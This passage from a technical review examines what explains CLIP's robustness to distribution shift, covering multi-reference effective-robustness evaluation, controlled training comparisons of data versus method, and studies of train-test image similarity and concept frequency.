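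Miller and colleagues had seen a similar effect with CIFAR-10. They tested classifiers trained on ImageNet directly on CIFAR-10 and its reproduction. These classifiers lay above the line for models trained on CIFAR-10, and their scores on the two test sets were closer together. Miller and colleagues expected this, because a model that never trained on CIFAR-10 should have no advantage on the original over the reproduction.

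Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that changing the reference can reverse the comparison. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test set. With ImageNet as the reference, the line for the YFCC models lay mostly above the line for the ImageNet models, so the YFCC models looked more robust. When they instead used a test set taken from YFCC as the reference, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher, and those models looked more robust.

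In both comparisons, the group that looked more robust was the one whose training data did not match the reference. On ImageNet-R, changing the reference did not reverse the order, but it removed most of the YFCC models' advantage. Shi and colleagues found the same problem without CLIP or captions, when they compared ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. The ImageNet models looked more robust when CIFAR-10 was the reference and less robust when ImageNet was.

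### Adjusting for two reference sets

Shi and colleagues proposed using both references at once. They call the original method single-ID evaluation and their own multi-ID evaluation. If x is a model's accuracy on the first reference set and y its accuracy on the second, the predicted OOD accuracy is

β(x, y) = expit(w_x × logit(x) + w_y × logit(y) + b)

Multi-ID effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus β(x, y), the OOD accuracy predicted from its accuracies x and y on two reference test sets. The predictions form a plane instead of the line used with one reference set. A positive value means the model does better on the shifted images than expected from both reference accuracies together.

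The second reference needs labelled images, but a web collection has only captions, so Shi and colleagues made the labels automatically. For YFCC, they compared each picture's tags with the ImageNet class names, and for LAION they used the whole caption. They accepted a label only if the text matched exactly one class. They set aside 50 test pictures from every class with at least 100 labelled pictures and kept them out of the training data. This gave a YFCC test set of 22,550 pictures in 451 classes and a LAION test set of 20,400 pictures in 408 classes. Some of the labels must be wrong, since a caption can name an object that isn't in the picture. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that human labelling would give a better test set.

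To fit the plane, they needed models with many combinations of the two reference scores. They trained some on 5% to 50% of a single dataset and others on mixtures of ImageNet with YFCC or with LAION-15M, a random sample of 15 million pairs from LAION-400M. The mixtures fill the space between the two groups of models trained on only one dataset. The comparison between ImageNet and LAION involved 107 models, of which 37 were trained on ImageNet, 14 on LAION and 56 on mixtures.

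The table shows how that comparison changed when Shi and colleagues added the LAION reference. The last two columns give the average effective robustness of the 14 LAION models, in percentage points.

| OOD test set | R² with ImageNet as reference | R² with both references | LAION models, ImageNet as reference | LAION models, both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
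| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.24 | +1.77 |
| Average | | | +5.96 | 0.00 |

With ImageNet as the only reference, the LAION models averaged 5.96 points above the line through all 107 models, and the ImageNet models averaged 5.05 points below it. With both references, both averages were practically zero. In a separate comparison, the YFCC models' advantage shrank from 2.59 points to 0.77. Fang et al. and Nguyen et al. had earlier found gains for CLIP models using ImageNet as the only reference. Shi et al. conclude that such gains come from the mismatch between the reference and the training data.

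The change is largest on the two sets of renditions. For this mixed group of models, ImageNet accuracy alone is a very weak predictor of ImageNet-R accuracy, but ImageNet and LAION accuracy together predict it closely. The average prediction error fell from 9.23 points to 1.32. Adding a second variable cannot worsen a regression's fit to the models it is based on, but the rise in R² from 0.216 to 0.982 is far larger than an extra variable would normally produce. LAION accuracy therefore carries information about performance on renditions that ImageNet accuracy does not.

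As a tougher test, Shi and colleagues checked whether the plane predicts the accuracy of models not used to fit it. They used OpenCLIP models that other researchers had trained on the full LAION-400M. When they used both references instead of ImageNet alone, these models' effective robustness fell from 39.80 points to 7.49 on ImageNet-R and from 38.92 to −1.31 on ImageNet-Sketch. The average over the four test sets fell from 22.59 points to 1.30.

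The adjustment removes most of OpenCLIP's apparent advantage, but the remaining 7.49 points on ImageNet-R are still more than five times the fit's average prediction error. They could reflect a real gain in generalisation, or an error from extending the fitted plane too far beyond its data. The LAION models used to fit the plane were ResNets trained on at most 15 million pairs, while the OpenCLIP models are vision transformers, a different type of network, trained on the full collection. The slightly negative result on ImageNet-Sketch makes it less likely that the OpenCLIP models are better at recognising drawings in general, especially as ImageNet-R includes many of the same sketches.

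Some models that went through further training also show effective robustness after the second reference is added. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their own LAION-trained CLIP models on ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch, these models' effective robustness rose from 3.47 points with one reference to 7.50 with two. They also tried WiSE-FT, which averages the parameters of a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning. Those models kept 10.21 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 7.40 on ImageNet-R with both references. Models trained with SLIP, which adds a second training task that uses images without captions, kept an average of 3.19 points in the YFCC comparison, down from 10.56.

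These are the best candidates in the study for training methods that improve robustness, but Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from them. SLIP's extra task changes the images the model sees, and it is unclear what an averaged model's training distribution is. If neither reference set properly represents a model's training data, its multi-ID score can be distorted by the same mismatch that multi-ID evaluation was meant to remove.

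### What the adjustment removes along with general accuracy

CLIP models are better with drawings than ImageNet models, often by a wide margin, even when their effective robustness is near zero. The multi-ID result means that their scores on drawings are about what one would predict from their accuracy on ImageNet and LAION images. It does not explain why LAION accuracy predicts those scores so well.

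One possible reason is that the LAION reference set contains drawings. Shi and colleagues chose its images by matching captions to class names and describe no step that removed drawings. They assume that ImageNet, YFCC and LAION images are closer to one another than to those in ImageNet-Sketch, but do not measure how many LAION test images are renditions.

If the LAION test set contains many drawings, accuracy on it partly measures skill with drawings. Adjusting for that accuracy would then remove some of what a model learned from drawings along with its general ability. This is an inference from how the test set was made, and Shi and colleagues do not report it. They do acknowledge that their OOD test sets may be less out-of-distribution for models trained on large web collections than for standard classifiers.

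The same thing could happen with a reference set containing only photographs. Among the 107 models, those trained on more LAION images probably had higher LAION accuracy and had probably also seen more drawings. The regression has no variable for the number of drawings in the training set, so it would attribute the benefit of seeing more drawings to LAION accuracy.

The near-zero average therefore does not show whether LAION models' ImageNet-R scores come from training on renditions or from a broader ability to recognise objects, which would help with both LAION photographs and unseen drawings. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by retraining CLIP without the drawings, but not by adding another reference score to the regression.

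For models with the same training data, Shi and colleagues recommend keeping the single-ID method and using multi-ID evaluation as a supplement. The two methods can rank such models differently. When the LAION models were ranked by effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the single-ID ranking (with LAION as the reference) and the multi-ID ranking had a correlation of −0.49.

The method's greatest practical limit is that it requires access to the training distribution of every model compared. Nobody outside Google can hold out a test set from WebLI, the collection used to train SigLIP 2, so outsiders have to adjust SigLIP 2's scores using ImageNet or another public set, which introduces the bias that Shi and colleagues found. Even if Google published the data, someone would still have to train dozens of smaller models on it, alone and mixed with other datasets, to fit the plane. Shi and colleagues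 used only two training datasets at a time because each additional one would require more models.

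## Training models on known datasets to separate data from method

Statistical adjustment uses finished models, which usually differ in many ways at once. Researchers who train the models themselves can choose the differences. If they use two methods to train models on the same images and then test both models on sketches, a gap in accuracy can't come from one training set containing more sketches than the other. They can also keep the method and change the images, so that any gap must come from the images. But they have to train new models, which are usually far smaller than the ones people use.

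### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

CLIP had beaten a ResNet-101 by 51 points on ImageNet-R at the same ImageNet accuracy, but the two models had almost nothing in common. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, listed five differences that might explain gaps like this:

- the size of the training set
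- the training distribution
- language supervision in training, meaning captions instead of class labels
- the text prompts used at test time, such as "a photo of a dog"
- the contrastive loss, a training objective that pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart

They left out network architecture because Radford and colleagues had already found that it made no difference to CLIP's robustness.

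To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and genuine captions, so they built ImageNet-Captions. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, where users add titles, descriptions and tags to their photographs. The standard 2012 version of ImageNet omits this text, but a 2011 release of the full collection gives the web address of each of its 14.2 million images. Fang and colleagues kept the Flickr addresses for the 1,000 standard classes, which left 642,147 images, and retrieved the text from Flickr. After they removed images that were missing from the 2012 training set or had profane text, 463,622 remained, more than a third of the standard training set. The text includes the class name for 94% of these images, though it can be oblique, as with a picture of a rocking chair titled "SILENT ROCKER".

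They trained a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on these images and captions. They also trained the image half of the same network as an ordinary classifier, using the same images with their class labels. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of both models and of two classifiers trained on smaller shares of the images.

| Model | Share of ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
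|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier | 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Classifier | 40% | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Classifier | 100% | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

When trained on all the images, the classifier beats CLIP on every test. This isn't a fair test of CLIP's robustness, because the classifier is also much more accurate on ImageNet. The classifiers trained on 30% and 40% of the images are closer to CLIP in ImageNet accuracy, and CLIP does no better than they do on drawings, though it scores slightly higher on ObjectNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP and the classifiers follow roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP models, so captions alone do not make a model robust.

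The two training runs also used different optimisation methods and different numbers of passes through the images, 32 for CLIP and 90 for the classifier. These differences could explain small gaps between the two models, but they are unlikely to explain why an effect as large as the one seen in OpenAI's models did not appear.

Half a million captions may be too few to teach a network much about language, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. With that encoder frozen, ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3% and ImageNet-R accuracy from 10.9% to 15.5%, which is about what the classifiers' line predicts. They also replaced each caption with a template containing only the class name. CLIP then reached 50.5% on ImageNet, slightly above the classifier, again without extra robustness. CLIP's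 low accuracy in the first experiment therefore came mostly from the captions, which conveyed less about the classes than the labels did.

### The evidence that pointed to the training distribution

Fang and colleagues next trained a model with almost no language on YFCC-15M, a dataset of 15 million Flickr pictures that does give CLIP effective robustness. They started from a network trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no text and learns to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

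This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. Their averages on the shifted test sets were 18.8% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both were above the line for ImageNet models. Captions still supplied the class labels, but only through a simple text search. This is the study's most direct evidence that the robustness comes from the training distribution, because changing the images from ImageNet to YFCC raised effective robustness and removing the language model hardly affected it.

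Researchers tested the effect of prompts in more than a hundred experiments on an already trained CLIP model, varying the class names, the number of templates and the wording, sometimes using random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect, because random guesses are equally inaccurate on every test set.

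To test the role of the contrastive loss, Fang and colleagues looked at SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which learn from pairs of altered images. These methods gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. MAE, which is not contrastive and learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, did somewhat better but still much worse than CLIP. The researchers could not explain MAE's advantage over the other three, so the training method may still play a small role.

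They ran no new experiment on training set size, and relied on the finding of Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues that models trained on part of a dataset stay on the line. Those earlier experiments used training sets no larger than ImageNet, which is about 300 times smaller than CLIP's training set, so training set size is the least securely excluded explanation.

Fang and colleagues concluded that almost all of CLIP's robustness came from its training distribution. In their account, language helps indirectly, because captions let developers train on varied web images without paying for labels.

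Later studies have qualified this conclusion. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question which of CLIP's differences from ordinary models produces its robustness. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) points out that ImageNet-Captions consists mostly of natural images, which may give captions little chance to help. When a training set contains both photographs and drawings of dogs, for example, the captions could help a model connect them. The study therefore trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of ImageNet-Captions and DomainNet, which includes paintings, sketches and clip art. CLIP was consistently but only slightly more robust. Its advantage was smaller when a whole domain was missing from training, and some classifiers then did about as well. Language supervision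 may therefore have a small effect that experiments on ImageNet-Captions alone could not show.

### Six sources of web images

If the training distribution matters most, the next thing to find out is which distributions help. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, kept the method fixed, using CLIP with a ResNet-50, and changed the source of the images. They compared these six collections:

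| Source | Image-text pairs | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 15 million | Flickr |
| LAION | 15 million | Web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web |
| Conceptual Captions | 12 million | Unspecified web pages |
| RedCaps | 12 million | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums |
| Shutterstock | 15 million | A stock-image website |
| WIT | 5 million | Wikipedia |

No source was best on every test, so a single robustness score would hide differences between them. On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced the same line. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the others. Some of these differences fit what the sources contain. The makers of RedCaps chose forums where people mostly post photographs, which would plausibly help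 more with ObjectNet's unusual photographs of household objects than with drawings.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained CLIP on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and the resulting line fell between the lines for the two sources alone. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs did not raise it above the line for the better source. They describe this as diluting the better source's robustness. The result complicates Fang and colleagues' explanation, which attributes CLIP's robustness to a "more diverse" training distribution. A random mixture of two sources is more diverse than either one, in the ordinary sense of the word, but the models trained on it were less robust than those trained on the better source alone.

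They also found a way to predict the result of mixing datasets without training a new model. When they averaged the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model with equal weights, the combined predictions fell on the same line as a model trained on an equal mixture of the two datasets.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model that resembles Miller and colleagues' but gives the training data a larger part. Each training distribution has two classes, centred on θ and −θ, and training produces a linear classifier that points in the direction θ, apart from random error. If the ID and OOD test sets have centres θ_ID and θ_OOD, then for large datasets

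probit(OOD accuracy) ≈ s × probit(ID accuracy)

s = [ρ_OOD × cos(θ_OOD, θ)] / [ρ_ID × cos(θ_ID, θ)]

ρ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise in each test set, and each cosine measures how well the direction learned in training matches the direction needed for the test. The number of training images and the amount of random error change both probit accuracies by the same factor, so they cancel out of the slope s. For a given pair of test sets, only the direction θ of the training data can change s.

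A mixture of n₁ images from one source and n₂ from another has the average direction (n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂)/(n₁ + n₂). The numerator and denominator of s are then each a weighted sum of the values for the two sources. When all these values are positive, the ratio of the sums lies between the two separate ratios, just as (1 + 3)/(2 + 4) lies between 1/2 and 3/4. A mixture therefore cannot outperform its better source in this model.

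The model is less informative about training methods because it assumes that a method can only add random error around θ. This rules out the possibility that two methods learn different features from the same images, so we need the experiments to test it.

The mixing result concerns a model's line, not its accuracy. A larger mixture can still produce a model that labels more sketches correctly, because extra images tend to move a model further up its line.

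Shi and colleagues later found that the reference test set can change the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues used ImageNet as the reference for all six sources, although none of the models trained on it. ImageNet and YFCC both draw heavily on Flickr, so ImageNet is probably a closer match for YFCC than for LAION. This would tend to make the LAION models look more robust than the YFCC models, and the choice of reference may explain some of the distance between their two lines.

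### Shared image collections and newer comparisons

Fang and colleagues had to build a dataset before they could compare methods. Public collections now make such comparisons easier. Teams can train different methods on the same subset of DataComp, a pool of web images and captions that Gadre and colleagues released in 2023. They can also do the reverse and train the same kind of model on different subsets, which is what DataComp was designed for.

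Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with DINO, an early version of the caption-free method behind DINOv3, in *Data or Language Supervision*. Both models had the same architecture and were trained for 20 passes through the same 10 million DataComp images. With a linear probe, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and DINO 66.4%. Both scored about 13 points lower on ImageNetV2, at 53.0% and 53.5%. On CIFAR-10.1, a reproduction of CIFAR-10, CLIP scored 82.8% and DINO 86.0%. Captions helped much more with fine distinctions such as identifying car models, where CLIP scored 74.7% and DINO 54.1%.

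These results agree with Fang and colleagues' conclusion, but ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 are both close copies of older test sets, and Liu and colleagues report no results on drawings. They did observe that CLIP tended to group images by the type of object, even when the style changed, while DINO responded more to colour and style, which suggests that the methods could differ on drawings. A network that groups a painted dog with a photographed dog should find renditions easier, but this would need testing.

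Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, made a similar comparison using two billion MetaCLIP web images. They trained CLIP on the images with captions and DINOv2 on the images alone, at sizes from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Their main test was visual question answering, in which a language model answers questions about an image using the vision network's output. At 1 billion parameters, CLIP averaged 52.3% and DINOv2 49.0%. At 7 billion, CLIP averaged 53.0% and DINOv2 53.9%, so which method scores higher on the same images can depend on model size. They also tested the models on ImageNet, on dividing images into labelled regions and on estimating depth. None of the tests measured recognition of sketches or paintings, so the study does not show which method generalises better to them.

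*CLIMP* (2026) compares transformers with Mamba, an alternative architecture, in CLIP-style training. Its best Mamba model averaged 35.2% accuracy over five variants of ImageNet, including two that test renditions (ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch), 2.0 points more than the best transformer. This small gain is not adjusted for accuracy on ImageNet itself, so it may only mean that the Mamba model is a slightly better classifier overall.

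*CLIMP* makes a stronger claim about ImageNet-O, where its models beat a CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times larger than CC12M, a collection of 12 million image-text pairs. The paper presents this as evidence that architecture can outweigh the amount of data. But ImageNet-O was designed for OOD detection and consists of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a good result there does not show that a model will recognise familiar objects in an unfamiliar style.

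### How the two claims about CLIP fit together

Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to its training data. Shi and colleagues find that the average advantage of LAION-trained CLIP models disappears when they measure in-distribution accuracy on both ImageNet and LAION. Fang and colleagues therefore seem to explain an advantage that Shi and colleagues deny.

The two studies measure CLIP against different baselines. In an invented example, a web-trained model and an ImageNet-trained model both score 60% on ImageNet, but the first scores 50% on sketches and the second 25%. Fang and colleagues would compare the two at equal ImageNet accuracy and trace the 25-point gap to the training images. Shi and colleagues would add that the web-trained model also scores higher on web images, say 65% against 45%, and that the ImageNet and web scores together predict both sketch scores. The gap is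 the same in both accounts, but in the second, accuracy on web images already reflects what the model gained from its training data, so it leaves no advantage unexplained.

Neither account gives the training method a large role. Shi and colleagues' ImageNet-trained group even included CLIP models trained on template captions, alongside ordinary classifiers.

The remaining disagreement is about how to describe the effect of the data. Fang and colleagues wrote that a diverse training distribution leads to more robust representations, which suggests an ability that would carry over to new kinds of image. The multi-ID result weakens the case for such an ability, and both studies are compatible with the simpler explanation that CLIP learned to recognise drawings from the drawings in its training data.

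### Cost, scale and the meaning of "the data"

Nguyen and colleagues say that full-size experiments on six datasets and their mixtures would have required a prohibitive amount of computing. They cite a ResNet version of CLIP that took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors, or about 256,000 processor-hours. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' controlled experiment used four processors for three days. Most comparisons of this kind are therefore small, and their models are weak. The CLIP model trained on ImageNet-Captions recognised only 2.7% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, which makes it hard to tell whether captions help with sketches.

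Nguyen and colleagues argue that small experiments are still informative. CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer fall on the same effective-robustness line as OpenAI's models, which trained on 400 million. This is good evidence that the effect of a data source carries over to larger models trained in the same way. It is weaker evidence that a comparison between two methods will hold at larger scale, because Fan and colleagues found a reversal in question answering.

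Even a perfectly controlled comparison of datasets can show only that the data caused a result, not which property of the data was responsible. YFCC and ImageNet differ in their subjects, backgrounds, styles, class balance and number of near-copies of test images, and replacing one with the other changes all of these at once. A developer would therefore still not know which images to collect.

Fan and colleagues came closer to isolating one property when they studied how well their models read text in images. They used another model to pick out images with charts, tables or documents, which made up 1.3% of their collection. A caption-free model trained only on these images scored 40.4% on questions about text and charts, up from 26.8% for the same model trained on the full collection. CLIP, trained on the full collection with captions, scored 36.1%. Both caption-free models processed two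 billion training examples, which meant repeating each selected image many times but using each image in the full collection only once. A comparable experiment on sketches would first require finding the drawings in the training set.

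## Finding and removing training images that resemble the test images

When a training set is available, researchers can search it for images that resemble the test images, then retrain the model without them. The simplest case is sample contamination, where the training set contains copies or near-copies of particular test images. A model that trained on a captioned copy of a test sketch may label that sketch correctly from memory. ImageNet-Sketch is vulnerable to this because its drawings came from Google Images, and a later web crawl can easily pick up the same files.

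### How an overlap search works

A pixel-by-pixel comparison would miss a copy that someone had cropped or resized. Most searches therefore compare embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a trained network converts images. The similarity of two images with embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower otherwise. For each test image, the search finds the training image with the highest similarity, called its nearest neighbour. If that similarity is above a chosen threshold, the test image counts as overlapping with the training set.

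The result depends heavily on the embedding model. Radford and colleagues first tried CLIP's own embeddings and found them poor at detecting copies. Different soccer balls, or different flowers of the same species, had almost perfect similarity because people would describe them in the same words. Two copies of one picture of fur or stripes could have surprisingly low similarity if they were resized with different algorithms. They therefore trained a separate ResNet-50 to match each image with an altered version of itself. That network is better at finding copies, but it is not meant to find other drawings of the same object.

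The similarity threshold also affects which copies a search finds. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026) used a copy-detection network with a fixed threshold to compare 25,417 evaluation images with three web collections. The search produced 1,195 candidate pairs, but manual inspection confirmed that only 15 evaluation images (0.06%) had copies in the training data. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but might have missed some of the 15. Manual inspection can't recover copies that fall below the threshold.

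### Copies in CLIP's training data

For the original CLIP, Radford and colleagues searched for overlap with 35 test datasets. They set a threshold for each dataset by inspecting the matches, then divided its images into an overlapping part and a clean part. Their estimate of the effect of contamination was the accuracy on the whole dataset minus the accuracy on the clean part. If f is the share of overlapping images, this difference is

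accuracy(all) − accuracy(clean) = f × [accuracy(overlapping) − accuracy(clean)]

The median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%, and nine datasets had none. Accuracy changed by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. A dataset for guessing the country where a photograph was taken had the most overlap, at 21.5%, but accuracy on it rose by only 0.2 points. Radford and colleagues suggest that the copies helped so little because their captions often did not mention the location.

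The formula shows why the effects were small. Suppose a model labels 70% of clean images correctly and every overlapping image correctly. With 2.2% overlap, its total accuracy is only 0.66 points higher than its accuracy on clean images. Overlap at that rate could account for only a small fraction of CLIP's 51-point lead over a ResNet-101 on ImageNet-R.

Radford and colleagues note that they could not check how many copies their detector had missed among 400 million images, and that the overlapping images may differ from the clean ones in other ways. In one video dataset, many of the overlaps were black frames between scenes, and accuracy on the overlapping part was about 20% lower. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also criticises the analysis for assuming that overlapping images have the same distribution as the test set. If the copied images are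 unusually hard, memorisation could raise accuracy on them to the level of the clean images, and the calculation would show no effect.

A more basic problem is that a test image counts as "clean" if the training set contains no copy of it. A test sketch of a violin is therefore clean even if that set contains hundreds of other violin sketches.

For one test set, the handwritten digits of MNIST, Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data, whether they searched for copies or for related images. CLIP scored 88.4% on MNIST, while a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of MNIST's labelled digits scored 92.5%. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the brittleness of deep learning, and instead relies on the hope that training on a very large and varied collection will make all test data effectively in-distribution.

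### Making LAION as dissimilar to the test sets as ImageNet is

To measure the effect of similar images, researchers have to remove them and retrain the model. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*. They measured similarity with embeddings from a CLIP model, which reflect an image's content and style.

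ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which test models on renditions of objects, resemble LAION-400M much more than they resemble ImageNet's training set. About 98% of ImageNet-Sketch images and 88% of ImageNet-R images had a closer neighbour in LAION than in ImageNet, compared with 17% of ImageNet's own validation images. Near-copies were far less common, but LAION contained them for 1,553 ImageNet-Sketch images (3.1%) and 297 ImageNet-R images, while ImageNet contained them for 18 and 104 respectively. Neither training set contained near-copies of ObjectNet images.

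CLIP was also more accurate on test images with close neighbours in LAION. It correctly labelled about 35% of the sketches whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of around 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a similarity close to 1. This does not prove that the neighbours helped, because a clear, conventional sketch of a dog is probably both easier to recognise and more common on the web.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP on reduced versions of LAION-200M, a copy of LAION-400M without near-duplicates. Removing the 50 to 150 million images closest to a test set lowered accuracy on that test set much more than removing the same number at random. Removing the most distant images did little harm until fewer than 100 million remained. Removing the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-like test sets but in several cases raised it on handwritten digits and house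 numbers, so the removed images were not the best training data for every task.

Such large cuts remove many images that have little to do with the test set, so the main experiment used a narrower rule. For each test image t, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the similarity s_IN(t) of its nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set. They then removed every LAION image x for which

s(t, x) > s_IN(t)

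If the ImageNet photograph closest to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.60 to it, a LAION drawing with a similarity of 0.72 is removed, while one with 0.58 is kept unless it is too similar to another test image. The pruned collection also includes ImageNet's training images, with captions such as "a photo of a violin". Each test image therefore has the same nearest-neighbour similarity to the pruned collection as to ImageNet.

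They repeated this for each of six test sets and for all six together, each time training a new CLIP model from scratch with the same architecture. The table shows how many images they removed and each model's accuracy in percent.

| Test set used for pruning | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66 | 50.21 | 23.33 | 72.90 | 59.70 | 43.99 |
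| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.62 | 49.58 | 23.47 | 72.74 | 59.47 | 45.08 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 68.34 | 44.78 | 22.70 | 69.35 | 59.52 | 44.12 |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 68.85 | 50.25 | 22.99 | 72.44 | 60.05 | 44.43 |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 68.71 | 46.92 | 23.44 | 69.48 | 59.60 | 45.08 |
| ImageNetV2 | 274,325 | 68.79 | 50.45 | 23.19 | 72.58 | 59.84 | 45.33 |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 68.75 | 50.14 | 22.70 | 72.82 | 59.37 | 43.73 |
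| All six | 12,352,759 | 68.05 | 44.12 | 22.15 | 67.88 | 58.61 | 44.39 |

Pruning against ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that test by 5.4 points, and pruning against ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that one by 3.4 points. Each also lowered accuracy on the other test, as expected, since the two sets share many drawings. The remaining changes are small enough to be variation between training runs. For example, ObjectNet accuracy rose by 1.3 points after pruning against ImageNetV2.

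The 5.4-point drop is small compared with CLIP's lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues would expect a model with 68.34% accuracy on ImageNet to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, based on the line for ImageNet-trained models. Their model trained on the pruned dataset scored 44.78%, about 30 points higher. They concluded that highly similar images contribute to CLIP's performance but cannot explain most of it, and that the size and diversity of the dataset help the model learn features that generalise.

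The 30-point figure uses only ImageNet to measure ordinary accuracy, and Shi and colleagues showed that this can exaggerate the robustness of web-trained models. But the conclusion about similar images doesn't depend on adjusting for ordinary accuracy. The pruned CLIP model beat an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 by 17 points on ImageNet-Sketch, where the ResNet scored 27.58% despite its 77.21% accuracy on ImageNet.

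The embedding model is a more direct concern, because it determines which images the rule removes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues recalculated the similarities between ImageNet and the test sets with a larger CLIP model, and the new values correlated with the original ones at 0.87 for ImageNet-Sketch and 0.90 for ImageNet-R. This is reassuring, but the two CLIP models may share weaknesses, including the trouble with copies of textured images that Radford and colleagues described. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that they removed every highly similar image.

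### How often a concept appears in training

A training set can also prepare a model for a test by containing many pictures of the same kind of object, even if none looks much like a test image. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this for 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets. Most were class names or nouns from captions, such as "goldfish", "hat" and "abbey".

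They counted each concept separately in the captions and in the images of five web collections. For captions, they reduced words to their dictionary forms and indexed which captions contained each word. For images, they used a network called RAM++, which tags each picture with the concepts it shows. The final count included only image-text pairs in which both the caption and the picture matched the concept, because the two often differed. In YFCC-15M, the picture and caption had no concept in common in 36% of pairs, compared with 5% in LAION-400M.

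The more often a concept appeared in training, the more accurately CLIP models recognised it. The relation was log-linear. If n is the number of matching pairs, then on average

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

where a and b depend on the model and its training set. Each tenfold increase in n goes with the same gain of b points. If b were 10, a concept with 10,000 examples would score 10 points higher than one with 1,000, and the next 10 points would require 100,000 examples. Udandarao and colleagues found this pattern across ten CLIP models trained on four datasets. They conclude that such performance does not amount to zero-shot generalisation, because the models had trained on the test concepts.

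The log-linear relation between concept frequency and accuracy might have come from near-copies of test images in the training set, since common concepts are likely to have more of them. To check, Udandarao and colleagues used the pruning method of Mayilvahanan and colleagues to remove the 50 million LAION-200M images most similar to their test sets. Accuracy fell substantially, but the relation remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million artificial images with artificial captions.

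This evidence comes from comparing different concepts, not from changing how often any one of them appears. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise, so adding examples might not help as much as the formula suggests. The counts also combine all styles, so a drawing of a goldfish counts the same as a photograph of one, and none of the 17 classification datasets in the study is a standard test of renditions. The results show how zero-shot accuracy varies with exposure to a class, but not whether a model can recognise a familiar class in an unfamiliar style.

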